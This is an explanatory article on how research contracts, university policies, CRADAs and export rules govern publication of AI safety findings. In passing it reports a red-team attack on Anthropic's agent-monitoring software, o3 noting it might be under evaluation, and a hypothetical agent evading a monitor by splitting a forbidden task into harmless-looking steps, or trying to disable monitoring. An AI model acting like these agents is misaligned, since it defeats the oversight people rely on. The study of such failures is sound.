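# Publication rights for safety findings in publicly funded AI research with industry partners

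## Who funds public AI research and what the contracts decide

Publication rights are the terms of a research contract that determine who may publish the results, when, and with what removed. They matter in artificial intelligence (AI) because universities and government bodies often study AI systems with help from the companies that build them. A company may provide money, computing power, data, staff time, or permission to use an unreleased model. Cofunded public research is research at a university or government body that receives any of this help from a company.

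An academic who tests a public chatbot on her own budget can usually publish whatever she finds. When her university signs a contract with the developer, it promises, in return for money or access, to keep some information secret or to show the company each paper before it appears, and those promises apply to everyone on the project. At Harvard University, the lead researcher must approve any terms on confidentiality or sponsor review before the university signs, then make sure the rest of the team knows about and accepts them. A doctoral student who joins in the second year may therefore have to accept limits on her thesis that someone else negotiated.

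Researchers without a sponsor still face constraints. Bommasani, Liang and Henderson, in *Safeguarding third-party AI research*, reviewed the policies of seven leading developers of generative AI and found that none fully protected outside researchers. Companies often block safety work through their terms of service, or suspend the accounts of people who report flaws. Unlike a suspension, which stops further testing, a research contract can affect the text of the paper itself.

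### What companies supply, and why access can outweigh money

Companies still fund a minority of AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the industry-funded share of papers at leading AI conferences rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022, and that public and non-profit institutions remained the main funders. If the count depends on what authors declare, the true share is probably higher. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) presents evidence that researchers funded by technology companies regularly fail to disclose it, and describes several papers that named a company funder but declared no competing interests.

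Grant counts also leave out in-kind support. Experiments on large models need more computing power than most university departments can buy, so companies provide cloud computing time and credits for their APIs, which let outside software query a model. They also lend engineers and share data.

Access to the system is often the scarcest contribution to AI safety research. A researcher who loses a company grant can apply to a government agency or a foundation for the same sum, but no foundation can supply an unreleased model or the logs of how a company's AI agents behaved. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely dictate what evaluators test, who does the testing and what the public learns about it, because developers hold the data, logs and models.

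The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) assesses whether developers could lose control of advanced AI systems. It accepts no funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments, and these companies have given it access to their models and large amounts of free use. Although METR is about as financially independent as an evaluator can be by the usual measure, it still has to negotiate with the companies over what it may see.

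Evaluators' access to a model affects what they can find. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes graded levels of access. At the deepest level, evaluators can test the upper limit of a model's abilities more rigorously and use nonpublic information to check the developer's reported safety results. Government testers get some of this deeper access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which ordinary customers cannot get. For outsiders in general, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access still depends on the developer's discretion and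 often amounts to sending queries through an API.

### Four kinds of agreement

Four legal forms cover most of this work, and they differ mainly in who signs and what changes hands.

In a sponsored research agreement, a company pays a university to carry out a defined research project. Nearly all of these agreements have a publication clause, according to *Contract Accord 3* (2019), a guide to such clauses from the University-Industry Demonstration Partnership (UIDP).

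A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract between the director of a US federal laboratory and an outside party, which can be a company, a university, a state government or a nonprofit. Under the U.S. Code, the laboratory may contribute staff, facilities, equipment and intellectual property but may not pay the outside party, though the outside party may pay the laboratory. The statute also lets the laboratory withhold joint results for up to five years if they would have counted as trade secrets or confidential commercial information had they come from the outside party. This protection is unusual because it covers what the researchers discover as well as the information the outside party provides.

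In a joint funding programme, governments, companies and often charities pool their contributions, and the researcher's institution usually signs a grant agreement with the body that runs the scheme. The largest example in AI safety is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the programme. The companies' money reaches researchers through a public body, which ought to weaken a company's hold on any one paper. The cloud computing and API credits that come with some grants are a possible exception, because the supplier may attach its own conditions.

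An access agreement between a developer and an outside researcher or evaluator lets the outsider see nonpublic models or records, often with no payment on either side. This form is the newest and least settled. METR's first tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude ran entirely under a non-disclosure agreement, as *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains, and METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies.

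Such agreements also shape how evaluators talk day to day. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. Only the staff directly involved may know which developer supplied an unreleased model or when the tests will run, and they refer to the model by an animal codename. METR warns staff that even confirming a lack of access can reveal information. It also asks them to avoid sweeping remarks such as "no lab can do this yet", since a listener might take them as inside knowledge. Some of these rules are METR's own precautions and may go beyond what any contract requires. But they still come with access, so the people best placed to comment on a company's models have to be the most careful in what they say about them.

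A project can fall under several of these agreements at once. A university team might hold a public grant that encourages open publication and an access agreement that forbids it for certain data. In practice, the stricter agreement determines what goes into the paper.

### Safety findings, negative results and embarrassing ones

A safety finding is a research result showing that an AI system fails, can be misused, or behaves in ways its developer did not intend or disclose.

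*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure found in March 2026, when a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The exercise exposed a bug that left "subagents", the helper programs to which an agent delegates work, entirely unmonitored. A misuse finding might be a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison when it would normally refuse. As an example of unintended behaviour, the paper cites work on OpenAI's o3 model. During one stage of training, the rate at which the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in the test than in use.

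Safety findings and negative results give a sponsor different reasons to act, though people sometimes group them together. A negative result is a finding that a method did not work. Suppose a company pays a university to try a new way of training models to admit uncertainty, and the method makes no difference. The company has lost some money and learned something. It has little to fear from the paper, although it may prefer that rivals waste time on the same method. If the paper never appears, the more likely reason is that the researchers found it dull or expected journals to reject it.

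If a university shows that its sponsor's chatbot, already on sale, gives dangerous medical advice, publication can drive away customers, bring in regulators and supply evidence for lawsuits. The sponsor therefore has a strong motive to delay or soften the paper. If the study finds the fault in a competitor's model instead, the sponsor may welcome publication.

Some results are both negative and embarrassing to the sponsor. An example is a study showing that a method of monitoring AI agents misses most sabotage, when the sponsor has told the public that it relies on that method. Much AI safety research is like this, because the companies that pay for work on safeguards also deploy them. Records of suppressed negative results in other sciences are therefore an uncertain guide to how AI companies will treat safety findings.

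### Five powers over a paper

A contract can let a sponsor read a paper before publication, comment on it, delay it, redact it or block it. Clauses combine these powers in many ways, and their wording does not always make clear which ones they grant.

The mildest rights a contract can give a company over publication are to read and to comment. A right of prepublication review gives the company a fixed period with the manuscript to check for its own secrets or an invention it wants to patent. A right to comment lets it propose changes that the authors can ignore. METR handled its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) this way. It sent the participating companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, as a notice and explicitly not as a request for approval, then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information the companies offered.

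A publication delay lets the company hold the paper back for a stated time and reason. The University of Calgary's *Publications and Sponsored Research Guidelines* are fairly typical. The sponsor usually has 30 to 90 days to review a paper, and the university will wait up to six months if somebody needs to file a patent or register other intellectual property. After that, the university is free to publish.

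Redaction means removing specified kinds of information from a report and publishing the rest. In university contracts, it normally covers information the company shared in confidence, which UIDP advises universities to agree to delete.

An approval right, or veto, is the power to stop publication altogether. Some universities will accept one in rare circumstances, such as a threat to national security or public health, and UIDP says that it should then last only for a limited time. Others never accept one. In *Publication*, a guide for university staff, Susan Ramsey of the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston lists it first among the clauses to look for in a sponsor's draft. Access agreements can also contain a version of it. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block an evaluator's findings, though the public would still learn that the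 assessment took place, and when.

These powers overlap. If a paper cannot appear until the sponsor replies, the sponsor can block it by never replying, which is why UIDP says that a company's inaction should not hold up publication. A delay with no end date has the same effect. Ramsey's list includes such delays, as well as clauses anywhere in the agreement that give the sponsor ownership of the study's data or results. A contract may promise free publication but elsewhere define the results as the company's confidential property.

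The harm from this power to delay publication also depends on the paper. A three-month delay does little harm to a theoretical paper on how models learn. If the paper reports a flaw in a product already in use, the product's users face the risk for those three months, most of them without knowing it.

### What each side wants to protect

Companies have three good reasons to want some control over publication. The first is to protect trade secrets, because an evaluator working in a developer's offices may see training methods or unreleased models that are unrelated to the assessment but valuable to a rival. The second is to protect patents, because a company can lose the right to patent an invention if it is published too early. A short delay generally solves this problem, and UIDP treats the delay as a shared interest because the university may want the patent too. The third is security,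 because a report could help attackers if it describes in detail how a company confines its AI agents, or includes a working attack on a model before the weakness is fixed.

Reputation and legal exposure are weaker grounds for withholding findings, though companies do worry about them. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may fear what an embedded evaluator will uncover, and that documents shared with an outsider may become subject to compelled disclosure. A company can fairly ask for accuracy and time to respond, but it is much harder to see why it should be able to keep a true, well-supported finding from the people who use its product.

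However, regulators, customers and other scientists can act only on results they can read, and users have a direct interest in knowing how a system fails. Universities also have legal reasons to protect the right to publish. In the United States, their tax-exempt status depends on doing research for the public benefit, and the "fundamental research" exemption from export controls requires freedom to publish. Doctoral students also need to be able to submit their theses.

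Researchers' motives deserve some scepticism too. Publishing helps them win promotion, and a striking failure in a famous product gets more attention than a careful null result, so researchers have an incentive to publish early and state their findings strongly. UIDP gives the example of clinical trials run at several hospitals, where one hospital's data may be misleading until the rest are in. A sponsor that knows the system well can catch real errors, which is a decent argument for letting it read and comment on drafts.

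The two sides' interests are closest on the security hold, a delay that gives the developer time to fix a flaw or the authors time to remove dangerous detail, because neither side gains from helping an attacker. The hold can often be short. Anthropic, for example, fixed the subagent bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

Researchers and their industry partners are furthest apart over findings that are accurate, reveal no secret method and make the company look bad. Several proposals for access agreements, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would bar a developer from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, while still letting it remove commercially sensitive material. Evaluators and companies were already at odds over the publication of findings in 2026, and this distinction will not always settle such disputes. For example, the rate at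 which a company's own monitoring misses dangerous behaviour is an unfavourable finding that the company could also plausibly call commercially sensitive.

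## University contracts: review, delay and approval of papers

A university usually decides what a sponsor may do to a paper long before anyone writes it. Its publication policy sets limits, and its contracts office negotiates with the company within them. US contracts usually let the company review a paper, have its own confidential information removed and delay publication to seek a patent, but not block it. How well these terms protect a safety finding depends partly on how long the review and delay can last, but more on what the contract counts as the company's information.

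### From draft to publication

Suppose a company pays a university to study software that monitors AI agents and lends the team an unreleased agent. A doctoral student discovers that the agent can evade the monitor by splitting a forbidden task into small steps that look harmless. She finishes a draft paper on 1 March and wants to submit it to a conference.

The university first sends the draft to the company. Harvard University allows a sponsor up to 30 days to review a manuscript before submission or publication, and another 30 when necessary. The sponsor may check for patentable material, its own confidential information and uses of its name, and may comment. The same periods apply to talks at scientific meetings and other universities, so the student would also have to wait before presenting the work. She could still discuss it with her supervisor, fellow students and collaborators, because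 Harvard insists that informal discussion of results remain unrestricted.

The UK government publishes a set of optional model research contracts, the Lambert Toolkit. Its guidance, *University and business collaboration agreements*, presents them as starting points for negotiation. Under the simplest, *Model Collaboration Agreement 1* (2018), the university sends the company details of the paper at least 30, 60 or 90 days before submission, as agreed in the contract. The company then has 15 or 30 days to object in writing. If it does not reply, the paper can go ahead, so the company cannot block publication by staying silent, a risk that UIDP warns universities about. An optional phrase, if included, reverses this default for confidential material that the company brought to the project, which the authors can then publish only with written consent.

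The Lambert contracts treat posting a paper in an electronic repository as publication. AI researchers commonly post a preprint around the time they submit to a conference, and often finish writing days before the deadline. A sponsored team has to finish at least a month earlier or miss the conference.

The company may then ask for changes. Under Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969, last amended in 2016), a company that thinks a paper discloses its confidential information must identify the sentences that do so. It must also promise to review the draft quickly and not to obstruct the paper for any other reason. Harvard does not let sponsors make or demand changes on their own authority, but the lead researcher must delete confidential information if an earlier confidentiality agreement requires it.

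Requiring the company to name the sentence it objects to limits its objections. In the student's paper, the company might fairly object to a passage that reproduces the agent's internal instructions, but it would struggle to explain what secret a sentence reveals by reporting that the agent evaded the monitor in 31 of 100 attempts.

If the draft describes an invention, the company can usually ask for more time. The Ohio Attorney General's *Publication Rights* sets out the default terms that Ohio officials and university technology offices drew up for the state's public universities. The terms allow 30 days to look for patent problems, then 60 more to deal with them.

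Other standard terms allow delays ranging from about one month, in the University System of New Hampshire's *Openness, Access, and Participation in Research and Scholarly Activities*, to about four months, in an older model clause from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* permits both a review and a patent delay but caps the total. The University of California's *Academic Policy* gives no number but treats an "unreasonably long or unlimited" delay as grounds for rejecting the contract.

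| Policy or template | Time to review the draft | Extra time | Longest standard wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| University System of New Hampshire | 30 days | Patent check falls within the 30 days | 30 days |
| Harvard University | 30 days | 30 days, when necessary | 60 days |
| Stanford University | Up to 90 days | Patent work falls within the 90 days | 90 days |
| University of Oregon | 60 days | Up to 90 days for intellectual property | 90 days in total |
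| Ohio Attorney General | 30 days | 60 days for patents | 90 days |
| National Academies | 45 days | 75 days for patents, or less if the filing comes sooner | 120 days |
| UK government, Agreement 1 | 30, 60 or 90 days' notice | A number of months that the parties fill in | Depends on the number |
| University of California | No number | No number | Not "unreasonably long" |

On these terms the student's paper could go out as early as 31 March or as late as 29 June. The later dates apply only if there is something to patent, and nobody can patent the fact that an agent evades a monitor. For most safety findings, then, only the review period should matter, which cuts Ohio's 90 days to 30. If a paper also proposes a repair, the repair may be an invention, and the company could then ask for the full delay on both the failure and the repair. Publishing the failure separately could avoid this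 delay.

Neither Stanford nor Harvard lists time to fix a flaw among the ordinary reasons for delaying publication. A company that wanted a flaw fixed before publication would have to fix it during its review period or ask the researchers to delay voluntarily. The review period is probably long enough to fix many software bugs, but it may be too short for a weakness that the company can remove only by retraining the model.

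Cancelling the project does not help the company either, at least under Agreement 1, where the university's right to publish survives termination.

### Who owns the finding

Each contract sets its own definition of proprietary information, which the receiving party must keep secret. The Lambert contracts call it Confidential Information. A narrow definition covers only what the company supplied and marked as confidential. The University of Oregon (2021) requires sponsors to label proprietary data this way before handing it over. Lambert Agreement 1 comes close to the narrow definition if the parties keep an optional phrase about identifying material as confidential. The UK government advises them to mark secret documents whichever wording they choose.

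Agreement 1 gives the university ownership of the results, which include all information and data the project produces. The company can block publication only of its own "background", meaning what it brought to the project. In the student's case, the agent, its documentation and any internal logs the company shared are background, while her measurements are results. The company can ask her to remove a quotation from its documents, but it cannot stop her from reporting how often the agent got past the monitor. The right to publish in Agreement 1 also overrides the rest of the contract.

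The outcome can reverse under the UK government's *Model Collaboration Agreement 4A* (2018), which divides the results between the two sides. One of its optional definitions gives the company ownership of every result directly related to the "composition, characteristics, manufacture, development, enhancement or use" of what it supplied. An agent's ability to evade a monitor is surely one of its characteristics, so the finding would belong to the company.

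Agreement 4A then treats any result that a party owns as that party's confidential information, whether or not anyone has marked it. Agreement 1 contains the same words, but they do no harm there because the university owns everything the project discovers. Under 4A, they make the student's finding the company's confidential information. The company may prevent publication of its confidential results if it cannot patent them or has chosen not to. It has to send the notice within 15 or 30 days, but it does not have to show that publication would cause harm.

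The student could therefore be kept from publishing a finding about a failure for longer than one about an invention. If the company chose to patent an invention, the contract would limit the delay for that purpose. The publication clause sets no end date on the power to block an unpatented result. The contract's general duty of secrecy can lapse three to ten years after the project ends, if the parties choose that option.

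A university lawyer could argue that a failure rate cannot be the company's property because nobody owns a bare fact. The template's definition of intellectual property weakens that argument because it includes rights to protect confidential information. The university would be better protected if the parties replaced the broad ownership clause with their own description when negotiating the contract. For example, the company could own improvements to its model while the university keeps all measurements of the model's behaviour.

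The UK government says in its guidance that a ban on publication is for "exceptional circumstances", but the blocking clause in Agreement 4A does not include that condition. A researcher who read only the guidance would expect more protection than the contract gives.

The guidance is also based on the principle that a company should get more rights the more it contributes, counting its background and staff as well as its money. In the basic case, the company pays the full cost of the research and gets a non-exclusive licence to use results that the university owns. At the other extreme, under Agreement 5 for contract research, it pays market rates, owns the results and can expect no academic publication. This principle may suit the development of a new material or drug, but in AI safety research the company often supplies an unreleased model that nobody else can provide. By the same logic,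 it could claim ownership of findings about that model, which are the findings it has most reason to keep quiet.

Even where Agreement 4A lets the student publish, it protects only an abstract, article or paper in a journal or electronic repository, or a presentation of one at a conference or seminar. A blog post or a letter warning the product's customers does not obviously qualify. If the company owns the finding, the student may be free to put it in a preprint but not to explain it on her own website.

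US universities tend not to let sponsors own research results. The University of California normally rejects contracts that assign the results to the sponsor. *Intellectual Property and Sponsored Research*, from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), describes licences that let sponsors use the software, documentation and databases a project delivers. These licences do not cover student theses or journal papers.

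Even a narrow definition of confidential information can leave disputes over results drawn from company data. Suppose a company shares six months of internal logs, and a student counts how many times the company's AI agents tried to disable their monitoring. The count seems to be a new result, but the company could argue that publishing it discloses what the logs contain. A contract would avoid this dispute if it named the kinds of statistics the university may publish from such records.

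### The export-control reason for refusing a veto

Harvard University's *Openness in Research Policy* (2014) bars the university from accepting terms that require a sponsor's approval of publications. Universities defend such rules on grounds of academic freedom, but American universities also have a practical reason based on export law.

US export controls restrict the release of certain technology to foreigners, including those already in the country. The Ohio Attorney General explains that a university may be exporting when it gives technology or source code to a foreign graduate student. Many AI laboratories could not work normally if they had to check each student's nationality against a list of controlled subjects before a group meeting.

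The exemption for fundamental research spares them this. It comes from the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 189* (1985), issued when officials worried about the Eastern Bloc acquiring American technology. A study for the government had concluded that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to these losses. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, unlike proprietary research. It made classification the way to control federally funded fundamental research when national security requires it, and told agencies to consider whether classification was needed before awarding a grant. COGR, an association of US research institutions, reported in 2025 that the Defense Department had reaffirmed its commitment to the directive.

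The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts some fundamental research from its export regulations under section 734.8 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Technology or software that comes out of such research is not subject to the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it, and they count as intending to publish if they are free to do so without restriction.

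Two kinds of sponsor review are compatible with the freedom to publish. A sponsor may review a paper solely to check whether it would compromise patent rights, if this causes only a temporary delay. It may also review a paper solely to check that it does not accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor provided. A separate allowance covers scientists who work for federal agencies and follow their agency's own review system. This matters for agencies such as NIST, which has cooperative agreements with AI companies.

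The University of California tells its staff that research no longer qualifies as fundamental if the sponsor's review will include deciding whether to withhold the results. The second permitted review covers only information the company "furnished", so a contract that protects what the company supplied fits the rule. A contract like Agreement 4A, which can also protect what the researchers found out, does not appear to fit, and a US university that signed it would risk losing the exemption for the whole project.

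It is less clear whether a sponsor's right to comment on a paper affects the exemption. The Ohio Attorney General thinks that a project will probably lose its exemption if the sponsor has any review right beyond the two permitted purposes, and Stanford University's checklist tells staff to look out for such rights. Yet Harvard lets sponsors comment, and a comment that the authors can ignore does not seem to restrict their freedom to publish. Harvard's reading looks better under the current text, although a cautious contracts office would state in the agreement that comments are not binding.

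The rule does not forbid a veto over publication, but it makes one burdensome. Results within the scope of the regulations become subject to them once somebody decides to keep those results proprietary, and can qualify as fundamental research again when the restriction ends. A university would therefore have to manage controls during the project, when students most need to share their work.

This gives contracts offices a strong negotiating position, because they can tell a company that federal law is the obstacle. It does less to protect individual safety findings. A statement that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not be controlled technology, in which case suppressing it would cause no export problem. The exemption also does not cover controlled technology that a company releases to the researchers for the work, so a company's model may need protection even in a fully open project.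 And it allows the company to remove information it supplied, even if the finding makes little sense without that information.

### Where the safeguards fail

Most of these rules have exceptions. Stanford's dean of research can approve a longer delay if the request gives a reason, names who will control publication decisions and guarantees the investigator the right to publish within a defined period. Harvard's Provost can grant limited extensions, which the contracts office reports to the Provost each year. MIT's *Research Policy and Research Support* rules out clauses that would damage its research environment, except in "rare instances". These controls are internal, so a reader of the finished paper cannot tell whether its authors worked under an exception.

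Some exceptions have good reasons. The University of Oregon replaced a stricter rule partly because the rule kept researchers from working with Indigenous groups that wanted to control their own languages and natural resources. Clinical studies that run at several sites may also need longer delays before publication. Stanford accepts up to 24 months for these studies, and Harvard generally no more than 18. Harvard lets its researchers publish sooner to alert people to an urgent and significant health or safety issue that would otherwise stay unknown. A similar provision would suit research on AI products already in use.

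A 1970 case at the University of California shows the risk of allowing exceptions to publication rules. The university's policy let campus heads accept publication limits in special circumstances, provided the limits did not amount to censorship. One campus signed a contract with the US Department of the Interior that required a government project officer to approve any release, and the department then refused to let the university publish the study. The university's president wrote to the chancellors that such clauses were unacceptable without a strong overriding reason. The sponsor was a federal agency, but a company could have used the same clause to block publication.

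A company can also avoid the publication policy by buying something other than research. In the UK, Agreement 5 serves this purpose. A confidential test of an AI system could be legitimate contract work, like a laboratory test of a bridge cable, but confidentiality becomes a problem when work that began as a service reveals something the public ought to know. A 1958 University of California regulation guards against this by keeping the university's right to publish even when it works for an outside client. The university also refuses commercial tests "involving controversial elements" unless every party to the controversy asks for them, so a company accused of selling a dangerous chatbot could not commission a test there on its own.

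Consulting is harder for universities to police because the professor signs the contract as a private person. University publication policies mostly govern contracts that universities sign. The University of California covers consulting in separate rules on outside activities, which require approval before a professor involves students. If two professors attacked the same model in the same way, the one working under a sponsored research agreement could probably publish after a month or two, while the paid consultant would have whatever publication rights the company had put in the consulting contract.

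Students and staff may also sign their own confidentiality agreements. Under the Lambert contracts, a university may show a student the company's confidential material only if the student promises to keep it secret, and under Agreement 4A that promise also covers results that the company owns. Staff and students must follow the company's information security policies whenever they use its systems, which in AI research could mean every experiment. A clause in Agreement 1 makes the contract the entire agreement between the university and the company, but it does not cancel a promise that a student made directly to the company.

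A doctoral student is badly placed to negotiate such a promise, because she may not know that the university would have refused the same terms, and her thesis may depend on the access. In 1962, the University of California's faculty senate affirmed a right to publish for everyone with an academic appointment "except registered students". Stanford protects students better by not accepting secret theses and by barring faculty from putting students on projects where an extended delay could hold up a thesis.

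Stanford also has the broadest definition of secrecy, which might cover some side agreements. It counts a project as secret if there is reason to expect an outside sponsor to restrict its papers for more than 90 days, or if the confidential data is so central that a team member without access could not take full part in the intellectual work. An unreleased model that only two named people may use could plausibly meet the second test. Read strictly, the definition could keep Stanford out of much of the evaluation work that companies now offer under access agreements, which may be a wider exclusion than its faculty would want. The university can apply the definition to a side agreement only if someone tells it about the agreement.

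A donor that pays for no defined project normally has no right to review or delay papers, so on paper a gift leaves the researcher freer than a sponsored agreement does. But gifts can come with informal expectations. A professor who hopes for another gift may soften a paper without any request from the company, and no contract would record it. Stanford requires that it be free to disclose who funds its research, but it exempts anonymous gifts if the donor does not ask for a particular line of inquiry.

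These policies and templates do not show what a particular AI company and university agreed in 2025 or 2026, so a reader needs the signed contract, including its definitions, schedules and any exceptions. Stanford treats a project as secret if any part of the sponsoring documents is not freely publishable, so it should be able to publish its agreements with AI companies, although the rule does not require it to. The Lambert contracts include an optional clause that lets a university state in its annual report how much a company paid, but this would not reveal the contract's terms.

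## Government laboratories: cooperative agreements with AI companies

The law governing US federal laboratories' agreements with companies requires the laboratories to keep some information confidential and lets them keep more confidential, including findings by their own scientists. A university, by contrast, usually has to find an exception in its own publication policy to keep a result secret for a sponsor. Congress passed the law in 1986 to help move government research into commercial products, and agencies now use these agreements, called cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), for work on measuring and testing AI.

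### What the statute keeps secret

The U.S. Code indefinitely bars a laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial or financial information that it obtains from its partner. For up to five years after the project's results are developed, the laboratory's director may restrict their release and may exempt them from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records.

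Results qualify for protection only if they would have been trade secrets or confidential commercial information had they come from the company. This test works better for a new alloy than for a safety finding. Suppose a government scientist discovers that a company's AI agent reveals stored passwords in 4% of trials. The company could argue that it would have kept this figure confidential, because it runs similar tests itself and never releases the results. If the laboratory accepts that argument, the figure can stay secret for five years even though a public employee produced it.

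The statute allows a laboratory to protect results from disclosure, but the director can decline to do so unless the laboratory has promised the company otherwise. Much therefore depends on the agreement between the laboratory and the company.

The same statute lets the government, in exceptional circumstances, require a company with exclusive rights to a laboratory's invention to license it to others, if the company is not reasonably meeting health or safety needs. The government could therefore require a company to license its repair for a dangerous flaw, but the statute's secrecy provisions contain no similar exception that would let it release the company's confidential records of the flaw.

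In 2021 Congress allowed agencies to extend the protection of results to as much as 30 years if the information could reasonably need that long to reach the market. The statute's example is nuclear technology. A company would struggle to justify 30 years for a failure rate, because a failure rate is not something it is developing for the market. It would have a better case for a collection of successful attacks on its model, because it could use them to train the next version.

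If a laboratory finished an evaluation in May 2026 and withheld the results for the full five years allowed, a journalist's FOIA request could fail until May 2031, when the model would probably be long out of use. The statute requires each agency to keep a record of its CRADAs but does not require it to publish the record or the agreements.

### How two research laboratories handle publication

Laboratories can offer the public better terms than the statute requires. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, under contract with the US Air Force. The laboratory's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2023) resembles an ordinary university contract. MIT has the first right to publish the results. The company gets 30 days to look for patentable material and accidental disclosures of its proprietary information. The lead researcher may agree to more time for a patent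 application, up to 90 days in total.

The template defines proprietary information narrowly. The company must mark the information in writing when handing it over, and anything MIT develops independently does not count. Data and analyses from the project are "Results", a separate category. The 4% figure would be a result, so the company could check the draft for its own proprietary information but could not claim the figure as proprietary.

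The main restriction on results is that the company may not publicly disclose unpublished ones without MIT's written permission. This protects the scientists' claim to publish first, but if the company wanted to warn its customers about a flaw before the paper was ready, it would have to ask MIT.

The company still has some control because it pays in advance and the laboratory stops work if the payments stop. Either side can also end the agreement with 30 days' notice. Rights that either side has already acquired survive termination, as do clauses that by their nature should outlast the agreement. MIT could therefore argue that it may still publish what it found before the company left, although the template does not list the surviving clauses.

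The US Department of Energy's national laboratories make fuller use of the statute. Under the department's *Stevenson-Wydler (15 USC 3710a) Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2019), a party can mark results as protected if they pass the statutory test. Both sides must then keep those results from the public for five years, with some exceptions. One exception lets them share protected results with customers and suppliers, under the same secrecy, to help commercialise the technology. A customer could therefore learn of a weakness years before the public does.

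A party may mark as confidential only the results its own employees produced, unless the other side agrees to more. This is an important safeguard for a safety finding, because the company needs the laboratory's consent to keep the government scientist's 4% figure secret. A laboratory that hopes for more work from the company may be inclined to consent.

The company has only a weak right to review results that nobody has marked. It has 30 days to send written objections, and the laboratory only has to consider them. The department also requires a public abstract when the parties sign and a final report when the project ends, even if it ends early because the company withdraws after an unwelcome result.

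The Department of Energy revised its rules in August 2026. *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026) still requires a final report, but laboratories must mark it appropriately, so protected parts may not reach the public. Laboratories and companies may now request up to 30 years of protection if they justify it in writing. The department can grant these requests as part of a "master scope of work", an advance approval that covers a class of projects. In principle, the parties could obtain decades of secrecy for a type of result before they know what the research will find.

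More AI companies are likely to encounter these rules. The Department of Energy has signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, for the Genesis Mission, its programme to apply AI to science, energy and national security (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*). Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* applies the CRADA statute's protection to "curated data" and "model data" from joint AI projects at the physics laboratory. A court or contracting officer might have to decide whether a record of a model's failures is model data.

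The department's terms for Genesis research awards, which are separate from those 24 agreements, put more pressure on the government to respond. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) describes the work as unclassified and publicly releasable, and the department puts technical reports online unless they contain patentable material or protected data. If researchers think a result may need classifying, they must send it to the department and restrict access to it. They can release it if the department has not answered within 30 days, or 90 days for certain nuclear information.

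### The AI consortium's open-ended wait

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. It brought together more than 280 organisations, according to NIST (2026), and MeriTalk names Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the members. Members generally join by signing a CRADA, so the 2023 template affects far more researchers than a contract between one company and one laboratory.

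Article 4 of the template, which covers secrecy and publication, has some terms that are good for researchers. Prepublication review lasts 30 days and covers only proprietary information, so a company cannot use it to contest a conclusion it dislikes. The article also has a whistleblower clause and a provision that overrides click-through licences, the terms a user accepts by pressing a button before using software. These licences often restrict safety testing, but under the provision a researcher doing consortium work does not give up rights by pressing "accept".

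Members may not disclose even their own results until NIST has published the collective results, and the template sets no deadline for NIST to publish.

A university team in a group on evaluation methods might discover in spring 2024 that a popular test for dangerous chemistry knowledge misses half of the harmful answers when the questions are not in English. If only the 30-day review applied, the team could publish by the summer. But the timing rule would make it wait for NIST, with no deadline to enforce. NIST may itself be waiting for another member's data or for a new administration to decide its priorities.

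The consortium's history suggests such a wait could be long. Its work began in January 2024, and in July 2026 NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said activities would "resume in earnest" the following month. NIST is also restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Anyone in that group who had an unpublished result when work stopped would not have known how long the wait would last.

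A member can leave on 30 days' notice, but leaving would let the team publish its result only if the duty to wait ended with the membership. Confidentiality duties commonly outlast the contracts that create them, so a university should settle whether this one does before it signs.

NIST has sensible reasons for publishing jointly. If twenty members run the same test, the first to finish may publish a result that the other members' data contradict. Companies may also be less willing to contribute data if a competitor can use them in a paper first. Universities accept similar publication delays for clinical trials at several hospitals, but they limit how long the delays can last. A limit here would have preserved most of the benefit of joint publication.

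The open-ended wait may also cause problems under US export rules. The exemption for fundamental research allows temporary checks for patents and a company's proprietary information. A hold of unknown length while a government agency prepares a joint report fits neither category. A university could argue that the restriction is temporary, but it could not give an end date.

The template limits the harm by excluding national security testing of specific models. Most consortium results will therefore probably concern testing methods, and a discovery that a named company's unreleased model could help someone build a weapon would probably arise under a different agreement. Findings about methods still matter for safety, because developers may have released several models after relying on a standard test that misses dangerous behaviour.

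| Template | Who publishes first | Review of drafts | Longest wait for an ordinary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2023) | MIT | 30 days, for patents and the company's proprietary information | 90 days, if there is a patent to file |
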